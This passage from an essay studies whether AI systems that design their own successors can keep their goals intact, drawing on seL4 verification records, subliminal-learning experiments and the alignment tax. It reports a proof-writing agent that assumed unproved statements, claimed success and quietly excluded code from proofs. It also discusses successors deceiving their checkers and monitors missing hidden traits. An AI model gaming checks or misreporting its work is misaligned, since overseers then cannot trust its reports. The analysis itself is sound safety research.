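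Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reached a related result for AI systems that design their own descendants while humans decide how much computing each one gets. A lineage's long-run success depends on a geometric mean across generations, which a few very bad generations can drag down, rather than on its immediate success. Within a generation, however, the ordinary average matters. If a thousand copies each run an independent 10% risk of destruction, the lineage loses about 10% of them, but if one event destroys them all, earlier growth can't make up for the loss.

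A trait that slows a lineage's growth in normal times can therefore still win if it protects the lineage against shocks that hit all of it at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) derives this result in a model where alignment with humans slows an AI lineage's replication in normal times but can improve its chances of being restored after a shock. If aligned and self-directed systems get the same restoration and the same rewards, alignment has no offsetting benefit. I doubt that A gets much of this protection, because checking goals provides it only by preventing disasters that B's own reliability tests would miss.

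Finally, the lineages in the model never affect each other. Real lineages might trade, which could spread the benefits of B's faster growth to A, or B might use its lead to take what A has. They might also face the same limits on growth. Chevin simulated a mutant that grows slightly faster than its rival in an environment that can support a limited number of organisms. When both types face the same limit, the mutant's advantage shrinks to nothing as the population approaches it, and the ratio between them stops changing. A similar shared limit on A and B, such as a maximum speed of expansion, would stop A's losses from growing further.

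## Whether verification methods carry over to new designs

A's costs will shrink quickly only if the methods that worked on one successor also work on the next. In the comments under the original essay, the proponent of the three-step argument and an early critic debated whether the methods would carry over.

### A problem that is solved once or one that grows

The critic first considered a time a thousand years after AI systems start improving themselves, when agents would be taking stars apart and the theory of how to give a mind a chosen goal would be long finished. An agent could then be fairly sure of its successor's goals using about one joule of energy, roughly enough to lift an apple one metre. Because a hostile successor would do enormous damage, any sensible agent would use ten times the energy it needed and check everything twice.

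The critic accepted that the early period would be hard, because the first AI system to want a successor would have to work out most of the theory of goal transfer. But that system would be smarter than the people who built it, and it could inspect its own workings. If its makers had given it only a crude version of their values, its goals might also be simple to copy. After the first upgrade, it would have its goals in a usable form, a body of theory and a more capable mind. The critic called the early work a "largely 1 time cost" and expected later upgrades to be almost trivial. A different design might need different mathematics, but not a new theory.

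On this view, competition acts on only a few generations. If A loses 10% of its resources in each of five generations, it ends up with 59% of B's resources and loses nothing after that.

The proponent replied that the one-joule estimate assumes that agents have settled on a standard, thoroughly tested design, which is plausible but far from certain. Even if they eventually do, very many successions could occur within a few years before then. The proponent's example was a neural network that acquires the goal of making paperclips during training and then seeks to create a version of itself that runs on specialised hardware. Ensuring that the new network has the same goal doesn't look trivial.

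The critic then asked why the problem would take such powerful minds more than five minutes. The proponent answered that the problem changes as the minds become more powerful. A superintelligence could almost certainly align a human-sized mind in five minutes, but it might not be able to do the same for another superintelligence, so the difficulty might never fade, however capable the agents become.

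Let *V*(*a*, *b*) be the effort that an agent of ability *a* needs to check a mind of ability *b*. Both sides agree that *V* falls if *a* rises while *b* stays the same. But A always wants a successor at least as able as itself, so *a* and *b* rise together. Doubling both abilities would halve the effort if *V* were proportional to *b*/*a*<sup>2</sup>, but double it if *V* were proportional to *b*<sup>2</sup>/*a*. Neither side gave a reason to prefer one formula to the other.

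Counting only joules, as the critic does, also leaves out delay. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person does about nine and a half years of human thinking in five minutes. It can check a great deal in that time, but rivals that think as fast can also grow a great deal. The critic's case is therefore strongest for the cost of inspection, which the previous section suggested was probably A's smallest concern.

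### A peak in the middle

Cotton-Barratt applied his safety tax functions to AI and guessed that the tax would peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, then fall.

He expects the tax to be low at first, because systems about as good as people at research and planning have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build a power base or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret. In the middle period, AI may have automated some kinds of research far more than others. Capability research could easily get ahead of safety research, because its progress is easier to measure and it probably needs less philosophical judgement.

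He thinks that by the time strong superintelligence arrives, people and AI systems will have had a lot of practice aligning slightly weaker systems. They will have worked out much of the general theory, so a new system will need only some study of its own peculiarities. He also expects there to be minds that do mostly safe thinking because of how they are built and so won't need much oversight. He admits that a new paradigm could make the practical methods obsolete, but expects some higher-level habits of work to survive. He says he is not very confident in any of this.

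The tax is low at the start because a weak system would find it hard to take power from humanity. That doesn't help A, which hands its successor power voluntarily. Even a fairly stupid successor could ruin A's plans for the forest if A put it in charge.

The later fall would help A much more, and I think it is the best argument for a largely one-time cost, since A can keep general theory. But Cotton-Barratt still predicts a small tax at maturity, and each new design would have its own peculiarities to study. Whether this recurring cost compounds depends on whether the amount of study grows with the system's size and ability.

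### Asking the original

A might also avoid much of the problem by keeping a copy of its original self. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years, proposes storing whole minds. When a hard decision came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of a stored mind and ask it what to do. Digital error correction could keep the stored version exact for billions of years, and duplicates in many places would protect it from local accidents.

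One way errors build up is that each generation checks the next against itself, so small changes accumulate. A's descendants avoid this if they check every design against the original, and the hundredth successor then has no more inherited error than the first.

But the original has to understand what its descendants are asking. By the hundredth generation, somebody would have to explain a hundred generations of science to it, and a descendant that now preferred lakes could slant the explanation. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests waking several copies, informing them in different ways, and letting some advise on how to inform the others. The copies would then discuss the decision. The institution could also frequently reset its ordinary workers to a well-tested state. Less experienced supervisors would oversee the workers that needed years of experience. These supervisors might not understand every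 decision, but they could still block a catastrophic one.

For drift that is effectively random, the report proposes a majority vote among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds. If their errors are independent, this requires few voters. When each voter is wrong one time in ten, a majority vote among five is wrong about 0.9% of the time, among eleven about 0.03%, and among 41 less than once in a billion. Because the error shrinks exponentially as the number of voters rises, A could keep the sum of the failure chances at all future successions finite by increasing the number of voters only with the logarithm of the number of generations.

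Copies of one mind are unlikely to make independent errors. If a design can fool one copy of A by pretending to want forests, it will probably fool the other forty. Voting among copies therefore works well against accidents but poorly against a successor that is trying to deceive them.

*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that, given enough investment, an institution could more likely than not eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to. Some of the measures it considers are extreme, such as keeping AI systems away from confusing inputs, or halting philosophy and even technological progress. A could hardly adopt such measures while B was still growing.

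### Goals in a separate component

Copying goals would be easier if A could store them separately from everything else it knows. A successor could then use the same goal component unchanged with a new model of the world and a new way of planning. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that competitive AI systems might keep their values in small, modular parts that are stored redundantly and insulated from other changes. He expected such systems to drift less internally, but thought competition would still change which values had influence.

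A goal component depends on the rest of the mind to refer to things in the world. Suppose A's component assigns high value to whatever A's world model labels "forest", and that the label depends on how much green appears in satellite images. A successor with a better world model might have no such label, because it tracks individual organisms and soil chemistry. Somebody has to decide which of the successor's concepts count as a forest. A careless translation might produce an agent that paints deserts green, even though the goal component itself is unchanged.

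With a separate goal component, A can therefore copy its goals with almost no effort, but it must still translate them whenever a successor's concepts change. Those changes may become smaller as the successor's picture of the world becomes more accurate. The proponent of the three-step argument doubted that powerful systems will have separate goal components. Human values seem to be spread over many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and learning something new can alter any of them. Today's neural networks are messy too, and keeping a part labelled "goals" the same wouldn't guarantee that the network still pursued them.

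### Expensive checks for the riskiest tasks

One proposal is to reserve expensive, very safe systems for a few dangerous tasks, which would lower A's costs even if no verification method carried over to new designs. The expensive system might be a more heavily vetted model, or an ordinary one with much more monitoring. An organisation can also redesign its work so that fewer tasks are dangerous. Companies do this when they give only a few trusted employees direct access to the bank account and make everyone else submit a request.

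This would be most useful after a handover, when A has thousands of copies doing mostly harmless work. A could let a copy count trees with little supervision and save the most demanding checks for copies that design new agents. But the remaining checking work compounds unless A can keep shrinking the share of dangerous tasks as its lineage grows.

### Messy minds and new architectures

*Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* argues for a recurring cost partly through a story. An AI that wants paperclips has copied itself to a rented server with a hardware accelerator, a chip that would let it run much faster. Its network has the wrong pattern of connections for the chip, so it needs a successor with a different structure. It can transfer most of its weights (the numbers that determine what a network does) automatically and train the result to like paperclips. When it looks inside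 the new network, it finds a cluster of neurons that seems to represent paperclips, but it isn't sure exactly how they work.

The paperclip AI eventually devises the best possible checking procedure, which takes two days. It then discovers 1,193 copies of a rival AI that are experimenting recklessly with successors. Many successors don't work and others barely resemble the originals, but some succeed. The paperclip AI calculates that it will fall permanently behind unless it releases its own successor within two hours, so it runs a shortened check and hopes that is enough.

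The essay presents this story as an illustration and describes two superintelligences appearing so close together as unlikely. Still, the story shows how inspection can take more resources than an agent can spare even when its theory is perfect, as it does for the paperclip AI, which has finished its research.

The essay also argues that an early AI would go through many changes of architecture (the basic plan of a mind) before further changes stopped being worthwhile. Tools for interpreting one architecture may not work on the next. For instance, a tool that looks for a paperclip cluster is useless if the new network stores the concept of paperclips in a completely different way.

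A commenter replied that builders could avoid messy models. Another argued that future networks will be sparser, with fewer connections between their parts, making them faster and easier to verify. For example, a system with 30 yes-or-no inputs has about a billion possible input combinations, far too many for a person to examine one by one. If the system consists of three separate parts with ten inputs each, a checker has to examine only 3,072 combinations, plus how the parts fit together. Without this separation, each extra input doubles the work, so checking every combination soon becomes impractical.

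If designs that are easy to check are also the fastest, A gives up nothing by choosing them, and B will choose them too. According to the essay, sparser models might be much easier to verify, but checking them probably wouldn't become almost effortless. Designs range from clear to messy, and an agent that uses only clear ones loses something by rejecting the rest. As a fraction of the agent's resources, that loss "might remain bounded away from zero" for a very long time. This is the constant cost in the model. It also seems to me more serious than the cost of the tools, because even perfect tools for checking clear designs don't help A with a messy one that works better.

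### Tomasik's doubts

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik expects that an advanced AI may be a "society" of interacting parts without any overall goal written down anywhere. Its behaviour would depend on which parts were strongest at the moment, much as a country's policy depends on which groups are powerful. Checking each part's goals might then do little to predict what the whole will do. He adds that computers are much easier to alter than brains, so AI could speed up goal drift unless somebody works hard to prevent it.

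He thinks preserving goals is especially hard in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow into large ones. Suppose an error in A's knowledge of its successor doubles with every year of the successor's experience. To predict the successor's goals ten years further ahead, A would need to know its starting state about a thousand times more precisely. Every inspection would then go out of date, however good A's theory was.

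However, A doesn't need to predict everything its successor will think. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast because it corrects each error while the error is small. Similarly, if A's successors regularly compare their goals with a stored original and repair any difference, the goals can stay constant even while everything else about the successors is chaotic. The repairs would be a recurring cost, but that cost wouldn't have to grow exponentially. This works only if a drifting successor still wants the repair or others can force it to accept one.

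Tomasik gives a reason to think the cost might end. He compares a civilisation's goals to a golf ball that wanders around a course until it falls into a hole. Once an agent has achieved robust goal preservation, it has every reason to maintain it, and only a large outside shock will disrupt it. He still leans towards thinking the problem is hard, and he expects a lot of drift before anybody solves it.

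He also quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI must *prove* its changes correct, because otherwise it has some independent chance of failure each time it modifies itself and is practically certain to fail at least once in a billion modifications. This conclusion holds if the chance never falls below some fixed level. If the chances shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum, as in the voting example, an agent can survive forever without proving anything. Proof would still be the most complete way to remove the risk, and researchers have studied whether an agent could use it.

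### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether an agent that relies on proof could approve a successor that does the same. They called this the tiling problem, since the agents are supposed to repeat like tiles on a floor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the agents as taking an action, such as building another agent, only if they can prove that it will satisfy a particular condition.

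Let *T* be A's proof system, a set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. A acts only if *T* proves that the action will protect the forest. Suppose A considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same *T*. A can't list everything the successor will do, because there would be little reason to build a successor that predictable. A can prove only that whenever the successor acts, *T* contains a proof that the action will protect the forest.

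To approve the successor, A must also infer "this action protects the forest" from "*T* proves that this action protects the forest". A already trusts *T*, but it acts only on what *T* proves, so *T* would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

Löb's theorem prevents an agent A that reasons in a theory *T* from endorsing in advance all the proofs of a successor that also uses *T*. For any statement *φ*, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true" only if *T* already proves *φ*. A could therefore endorse the successor's future proofs that an action is good only if *T* already proved that the action was good. If *T* could prove the quoted sentence for every *φ*, it would prove every statement, including that burning the forest protects it.

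The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true", and let *T*′ be *T* with the added assumption that *φ* is false. Then *T*′ proves that *T* has no proof of *φ*. But if *T*′ contained a contradiction, *T* could prove *φ* by deriving that contradiction from "*φ* is false". So *T*′ proves that it contains no contradiction. By Gödel's theorem, *T*′ must then contain one, which means that *T* proves *φ*.

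A can avoid this problem by using a stronger system than its successor does, but only for a limited number of generations. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic. Let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T*<sub>0</sub> plus the principle that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, let *T*<sub>2</sub> add the same principle about *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that uses *T*<sub>5</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>4</sub>, which can approve one that uses *T*<sub>3</sub>. After five successions, the agent in charge uses *T*<sub>0</sub> and can't approve a successor that also uses *T*<sub>0</sub>.

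This cost is recurring, but A could start with *T*<sub>1,000,000,000</sub> and have enough trust for a billion successions. Each level adds only one more principle of the same form, so starting with many levels needn't take many resources. The loss of strength at each step probably has little effect on ordinary engineering. If this were A's only problem, and it could set a limit on the number of successions in advance, it could treat this as a one-time cost.

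Even so, a limit may not be necessary. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had described two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify switching on the next and none falls below a chosen level of proving power. The paper itself suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A would then be accepting a limit on its designs to make them easier to trust.

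*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the Löbian obstacle also makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning. It proposes two new logics that avoid the obstacle and still describe knowledge and belief reasonably.

Other researchers replaced certainty with probability. A system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements can hold accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, as long as it doesn't require perfect precision. Logical induction, a method from 2016, gradually improves its probabilities for statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved, and in the long run it trusts its future estimates more than its present ones. This removes much of the obstacle that Löb's theorem seemed to pose, since an agent can expect its later self to reason well without proving that it will. But the guarantee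 covers only later beliefs of the same procedure, which is far too slow for practical use. A successor with a new architecture is a different procedure, and trusting its beliefs wouldn't show that it has the original agent's goal.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) separates the original tiling problem from a harder one, in which an AI must build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy and helpful. It compares the general difficulty to royal succession and to keeping an organisation true to its purpose. It also points out that an agent may not fully understand its own goals, in which case it can't write down exactly what a proof should establish.

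The obstacle also may not matter for real AI systems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that recent progress in AI had come from statistical learning, not logic. It adds that proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. I find this convincing as far as it goes. The Löbian obstacle is a built-in difficulty for one very strict way of trusting successors, and it gives little reason to expect the effort of ordinary checking to keep compounding. The messiness of learned systems, which makes proof hard to use at all, is a better reason to expect that.

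### An observation that would separate the two sides

Researchers could test the two positions by tracking the ratio of the cost of checking a design to the cost of producing it. Both sides can accept that this ratio will fall within one architecture as checkers gain experience, but they disagree about what happens when the architecture changes. Suppose the ratio starts at a half and falls to a twentieth. If the methods carry over, it might rise to a tenth with the next architecture and by less with the one after. If they don't, it will return to about a half with each new architecture.

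In the second case, the number of architectures matters more than the number of generations. Suppose A loses 10% of its resources relative to B with each new architecture, and loses nothing more on further designs of the same kind. After seven changes of architecture, A has just under half of B's resources, whether the changes happen over twenty successions or twenty thousand. A's losses continue only as long as there are new architectures to adopt, so they will stop if there are only a few good ways to build a mind, even though A's methods never carried over.

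Checking can use a large fraction of what design uses and still take a small share of a lineage's resources. If design takes only 1% of those resources, checking that uses half as much takes another 0.5%, and both shares may shrink as the lineage grows. The ratio of checking to design also has to include the time A spends waiting and the value of the better designs it rejects.

A low ratio could also mean that the checks have stopped working. To rule that out, researchers could plant known wrong goals in systems with the new architecture and measure how much work it takes to find, say, 99 out of 100 of them. The checker's ability would have to rise along with that of the systems it checks. Otherwise the researchers would be measuring how easily a superintelligence can check a human-level mind, and nobody in the dispute doubts that it can do so easily.

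## What verified software and successive AI models show

Nobody has observed a long line of agents that each build a successor and try to give it the same goals. The evidence on whether the costs of checking recur therefore comes from cases that only partly resemble A's situation.

One such case is software that engineers have proved correct. The engineers recorded their hours, so we know roughly how much work it took to check a design the first time and again after a change. But they could write down exactly what the software should do, and they didn't have to worry that it would deceive them. A has neither advantage. AI models trained on the output of earlier models are closer to successors, because traits can pass from one to the next unintentionally. But these models don't choose their successors or give them any power, and the traits that researchers have tracked are slight, such as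 a preference for owls. Neither case includes a rival like B.

### The first proof and the second

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It has about 8,700 lines of C code. In 2009 its developers reported a computer-checked proof that this code does what a shorter specification says it should. With its supporting libraries, the proof ran to about 200,000 lines.

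Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Roughly 9 of those 20 went into research and tools that weren't specific to seL4, such as libraries, proof automation and frameworks for reasoning about code. The other 11 went into the seL4 proof. The developers expected a second kernel of this kind to need about 6 person-years of proof and 2 of development.

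Checking would then take about three times as much effort as design, down from about nine times. Reusable tools account for most of the drop, and experience would have to account for the rest. The lower figure is a forecast that assumes a similar kernel and the same methods. If every later kernel also took 6 person-years to prove, the average over ten kernels would be 7.4 person-years, and it would never fall below 6 however many were built.

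Designers once had to accept much worse systems if they wanted to prove them correct. In the 1970s a team at UCLA simplified its kernel so heavily to make proof feasible that it ran about ten times slower. In the later seL4 kernel, passing a message by an optimised route took 224 processor cycles, against 206 for a hand-tuned route in a comparable kernel without a proof. The developers hadn't yet proved that route correct in 2009, but *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof of a fast message path. In this field, at least, restricting oneself to designs that can be checked now seems to sacrifice little speed.

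B would also have wanted some of this work, because it found defects that even a builder who cares only about a working successor would want to find. Student projects and an attempt to run seL4 on a different processor had turned up 16 defects before the proof of the C code began in earnest, and the proof turned up another 144. Many of them could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The 20 person-years therefore overstate A's extra work.

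### The price of a change

The developers also recorded what it took to prove the kernel again after they had changed it.

| Change to seL4 | Work to make it | Work to prove the kernel again |
|---|---|---|
| A system call that runs a short, fixed series of existing ones | One day | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, Arm page tables and separate address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
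| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The second change altered about 12% of the existing code in the kernel's prototype and added another 37%. Most of the earlier work remained usable, and proving the result took only about 32% of the time the team had already spent on proof. The reply permissions were a much smaller change, but proving them took 17% as much effort as the original proof.

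The difference comes from invariants, which are statements that must hold before and after everything the kernel does. The team proved more than 150 of them, which took 80% of the effort in the first half of the proof. An invariant might require, for example, that every reference point to an object of the right type. Many invariants relied on the kernel creating and deleting permissions only under carefully controlled conditions, but the new permissions appeared and disappeared while messages were being passed. Some conditions that the old proofs needed were false in these new situations, so the team had to revise invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

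The work needed to check a change therefore depends on how many old assumptions it disturbs, and the size of the change is a poor guide to that number. This is bad for A, because a new way of planning might be a very small part of a successor's design and still undermine most of what A had established about how the successor pursues forests.

Maintenance has continued since. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) describes an effort nearly two decades old, with much work still planned because adopters keep wanting more processors, configurations and features. By 2026 the proof repository held about 66,900 theorem-style declarations, according to a simple scan in *PROMISE* (2026), a paper on a system for automating such proofs.

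The work a new version requires depends on what is new. Proofcraft, a company that updates the proofs for clients, says a new hardware platform takes between a few days and a few weeks, but that the combinations to test multiply, which raises the cost of maintaining them all. A new processor architecture takes much more work. In 2020, the verification team said 64-bit Arm would not be harder to verify than 32-bit Arm had been, because the 32-bit version had involved a lot of learning and work on other processors had already removed the difficulties of 64-bit arithmetic and addressing. But the two kinds of Arm chip control memory and privileges so differently that the team regarded the work as essentially a new port. It expected IBM's Power architecture to take significantly more work, because Power handles memory in yet another way.

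Not every older proof carries over when the kernel is ported, either. One of Proofcraft's roadmaps listed funding for the 64-bit Arm invariants and for a start on the proof about the C code. Finishing that proof was still unfunded, as was porting the proofs about security, initialisation and the compiled program. Researchers have also had to start redoing an older analysis of the kernel's longest possible response time, partly because both the hardware and the kernel have changed since.

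In this record, the work seems to recur with each new architecture more than with each generation. Knowledge from one port makes the next one easier, and minor variants take fairly little work, but each architecture still requires substantial new work. The record also has a selection effect that favours the optimists, because the seL4 developers designed their kernel to be provable and rejected features that would have made proof impractical, whereas A may have to choose among successors designed to be powerful.

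### Proofs written by AI

Most of these figures measure expert labour, which AI has begun to replace. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 200,000 explained steps from existing seL4 proofs. They tested it on 660 seL4 theorems whose proofs they had kept out of that training, and gave it the definitions and earlier results that each theorem needed. The model proved 51.67% of them. The best previous result on seL4 was 27.06%, which GPT-4 achieved on a smaller set of theorems.

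The same model proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three security projects outside seL4, so what it had learned applied beyond that kernel. Old proofs are evidently useful as training material, even when they can't be reused directly. But people had already stated every theorem and selected the supporting results. The test therefore didn't measure the work of deciding which statements to prove, which verifying a new system also requires.

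More recent general-purpose agents take on larger jobs. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a post from the team behind the proof-oriented programming language F*, reports that since late 2025 agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs. Galois' more cautious *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human to manage the project.

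*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the most useful labor estimate. Philipp, who works at a German security company, directed AI agents as they wrote encryption and networking software and proved things about it. For one encryption scheme, a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours. Philipp spent roughly six hours supervising an agent that did comparable work, which is one-fortieth of the time, or perhaps one-twentieth if his reviewing and preparation of instructions are included. He calls this single comparison illustrative. The guarantee was also weaker than seL4's, because for most of the software the proofs rule out crashes and similar errors but don't show that it computes the right results.

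A twentyfold saving on checking would help A only if the saving on design were smaller. In Philipp's project, the agents wrote the programs as well as the proofs, so the saving applied to both, and the ratio of checking to design could have stayed the same.

Philipp found that his method of checking carried over to new AI models. Partway through the project he switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and noticed no difference in quality. The agents also updated a file of instructions after each project, so each new project began with the lessons of the last. A prover can treat all agents alike because it examines only the code they produce. Agent A would like to check its successor the same way, but it can't list in advance everything its successor will do, so it has to judge the successor itself.

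People also had to decide what to prove and watch the agent, even when proofs were easy to produce. In one program, the agent swapped two items used to derive an encryption key, and every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified their order. The mistake surfaced only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with independently written software. When the agent could not prove some statements, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. Philipp forbade that, but the agent later excluded code from the proof in many places instead. He caught this by reading the work, and no automatic rule could replace his review because some of the exclusions were legitimate.

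For A, deciding what to prove is harder than proving it. A has to define exactly what "wants a forest" means for a mind that doesn't exist yet, and a faster prover doesn't make that easier.

### Traits that pass between models

AI developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. In 2026, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download, in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

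Researchers told a copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model that never saw the instruction about the animal, on those lists. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher that hadn't been given the instruction, and asked both students about their favourite animals.

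Students often picked up their teacher's preference. The effect was largest for politicians, whom van der Weijden and colleagues had added to the original list of animals. With Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, the student whose teacher preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. But students named some animals less often after training, and a model called Ministral showed almost no effect.

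Cloud and colleagues found that a trait passed from teacher to student only if the two shared a base model or had closely matching behaviour. Their partial explanation is that if the student starts with the same weights as the teacher did, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't make the student less like the teacher as measured by the loss used to train the teacher. This isn't guaranteed if the student starts with different weights.

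Later work mostly supports the boundary but makes it less sharp. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers would transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction, and concluded that none did. After training on OLMo's "cat" numbers, Qwen named cats in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% before.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked harder for weak effects in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using much smaller models and many training settings. They counted a student as having picked up a preference only if it favoured the animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, and half of those gained more than 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order,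 19% passed, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. Between two architectures, 14% passed, with a typical gain of 2.5 points. Both rates are far above chance, so a shared base isn't strictly necessary. A few gains were large, including one of 61 points between models that shared neither starting weights nor data order.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small set of added adjustments. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, produced the effect in a small model by training all the weights. Some researchers have also passed preferences between model families through ordinary filtered text instead of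 numbers.

If A builds its successor from a copy of its own base, some of A's goals may carry over without extra work. Tendencies that A has never noticed may carry over too, and filtering the training data won't reliably stop them. With a new architecture, most of these goals and tendencies don't carry over, so A has to put its goals into the successor deliberately, at the point where its old knowledge is least reliable.

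### A preference over ten generations

All those experiments cover a single step from teacher to student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten steps. They trained three copies of Qwen to prefer owls and had each one produce numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen on each set of numbers, had that copy produce more numbers, and repeated the process.

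The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to a set of 20 questions about animals. Models mentioned them in 55.6% of answers after one generation and 21.1% after ten. The original Qwen never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had moved from Qwen's in the direction that distinguished the owl-loving teachers. The tenth generation kept about 57% of the original shift.

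The internal trace faded more slowly with each generation. Its size in generation *k* was close to a constant times *k*<sup>−0.11</sup>, so the loss from one generation to the next was about 11%/*k*. This is almost the same as the 10%/*k* in the earlier model of growth. Both amounts keep shrinking, but neither has a finite sum. If the pattern held, each doubling of the number of generations would remove about 7% of what was left. After 100 generations, 45% of the trace would remain, though it would eventually fade to nothing. Ten generations are too few to distinguish this from decay that stops at some level above zero.

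These results measure drift when nobody maintains the trait, not the cost of maintaining it. They may also make inheritance look easier than it is. Every model began as a fresh copy of the same Qwen, whereas A's successors would differ more and more from one another. Vo and colleagues also chose two of the three lineages because those teachers' numbers were especially likely to pass the filter. They tested eight teachers that all mentioned owls in every answer, and the share of output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Teachers that looked identical in conversation could therefore give their students very different amounts of training data.

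### Whether inspection tools carry over

In the same experiment, Vo and colleagues left out the standing instruction that normally tells Qwen its name and that it is a helpful assistant. Without it, none of the 180 answers from the tenth generation mentioned owls, though the internal trace of the preference was still there for every question. They then added the difference in activity between a tenth-generation student and the original Qwen to the original's activity. The original mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers, even without the instruction.

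Nief and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a student trained with the standing instruction. It mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when the instruction was present and in about 13% when it was absent, compared with 9% for an untrained model. If A relied on conversation to check a successor, it could easily approve one whose unwanted goals appeared only in conditions that A hadn't thought to reproduce.

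Looking inside the model avoids that problem but requires a tool that fits the model. Vo and colleagues built their measure for each lineage from the teachers of the other two. It worked well because all three teachers had moved in nearly the same direction from the same base. Evidently, a tool built for one model can also work on another model trained from the same base.

They also tried directions that they could build from the original Qwen without access to any teacher. One contrasted questions about owls with factual questions. Its reading was positive in the first generation, but by the tenth it was indistinguishable from zero in two of the three lineages. Another contrasted owls with dolphins and stayed positive, but so did a decoy that compared dolphins with dolphins, so a positive reading wasn't specific to owls. These tools had lost much of their usefulness after ten generations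 of models with identical architectures, even though their makers knew exactly which trait to look for, whereas A would have to search for goals it hadn't thought of.

A procedure for building a tool may work on more models than the tool itself does. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that one test predicted which traits would pass to a student model in both Qwen and OLMo. The test is to take the pattern that a trait adds to the teacher's activity, add it to the student's, and see whether the student shows the trait. The researchers had to compute a new pattern for each model but could reuse the test. Tang and colleagues found that the test also worked in their small models, but only because it tracked the strength of the teacher's preference, which is easier to measure directly.

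Some evidence supports each side of the theoretical dispute. Methods carried over from one family of models to another, as the optimists expect, but researchers had to repeat the measurements, and some became outdated within a single family.

### The loss of capability

In 2022, the training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT slightly worsened its results on some standard language tests. Later studies found that such training harms reasoning more than other abilities. Whether losses like these shrink as models grow matters a great deal to A, because a constant percentage loss in each generation would compound.

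Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives a mathematical account. A model's internal state is a list of *d* numbers, which can be treated as a point in *d*-dimensional space. Suppose moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and moving it in certain other directions makes it better at particular tasks. If the safety direction is at right angles to all the task directions, safety training needn't affect any of those abilities. If it lies within the space they span, any gain in safety requires changing some ability.

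Young defines the tax rate *τ* as the square of the length of the safety direction's shadow on the space of abilities, where the safety direction itself has length 1. The rate therefore runs from 0 to 1. If training can move the model's state by at most a distance *B*, the largest gain in safety that leaves every ability unchanged is

*B*√(1 − *τ*).

A builder can get about 87% of the greatest possible gain without giving anything up at a tax rate of 0.25, and 50% at a rate of 0.75. The tax can effectively be negative, because improving an ability may also improve safety somewhat.

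The rate has two components. The first comes from abilities that are inherently related to safety because of the structure of the data or the task, and it does not depend on model size. The second comes from crowding. A model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions, so some overlap by accident. If *m*′ abilities are unrelated to safety and their directions are random, crowding contributes about *m*′/*d* on average, where *d* is the number of dimensions. With 400 such abilities, that is 10% in 4,000 dimensions and 1% in 40,000. If the larger model also has ten times as many of these abilities, the contribution stays at 10%.

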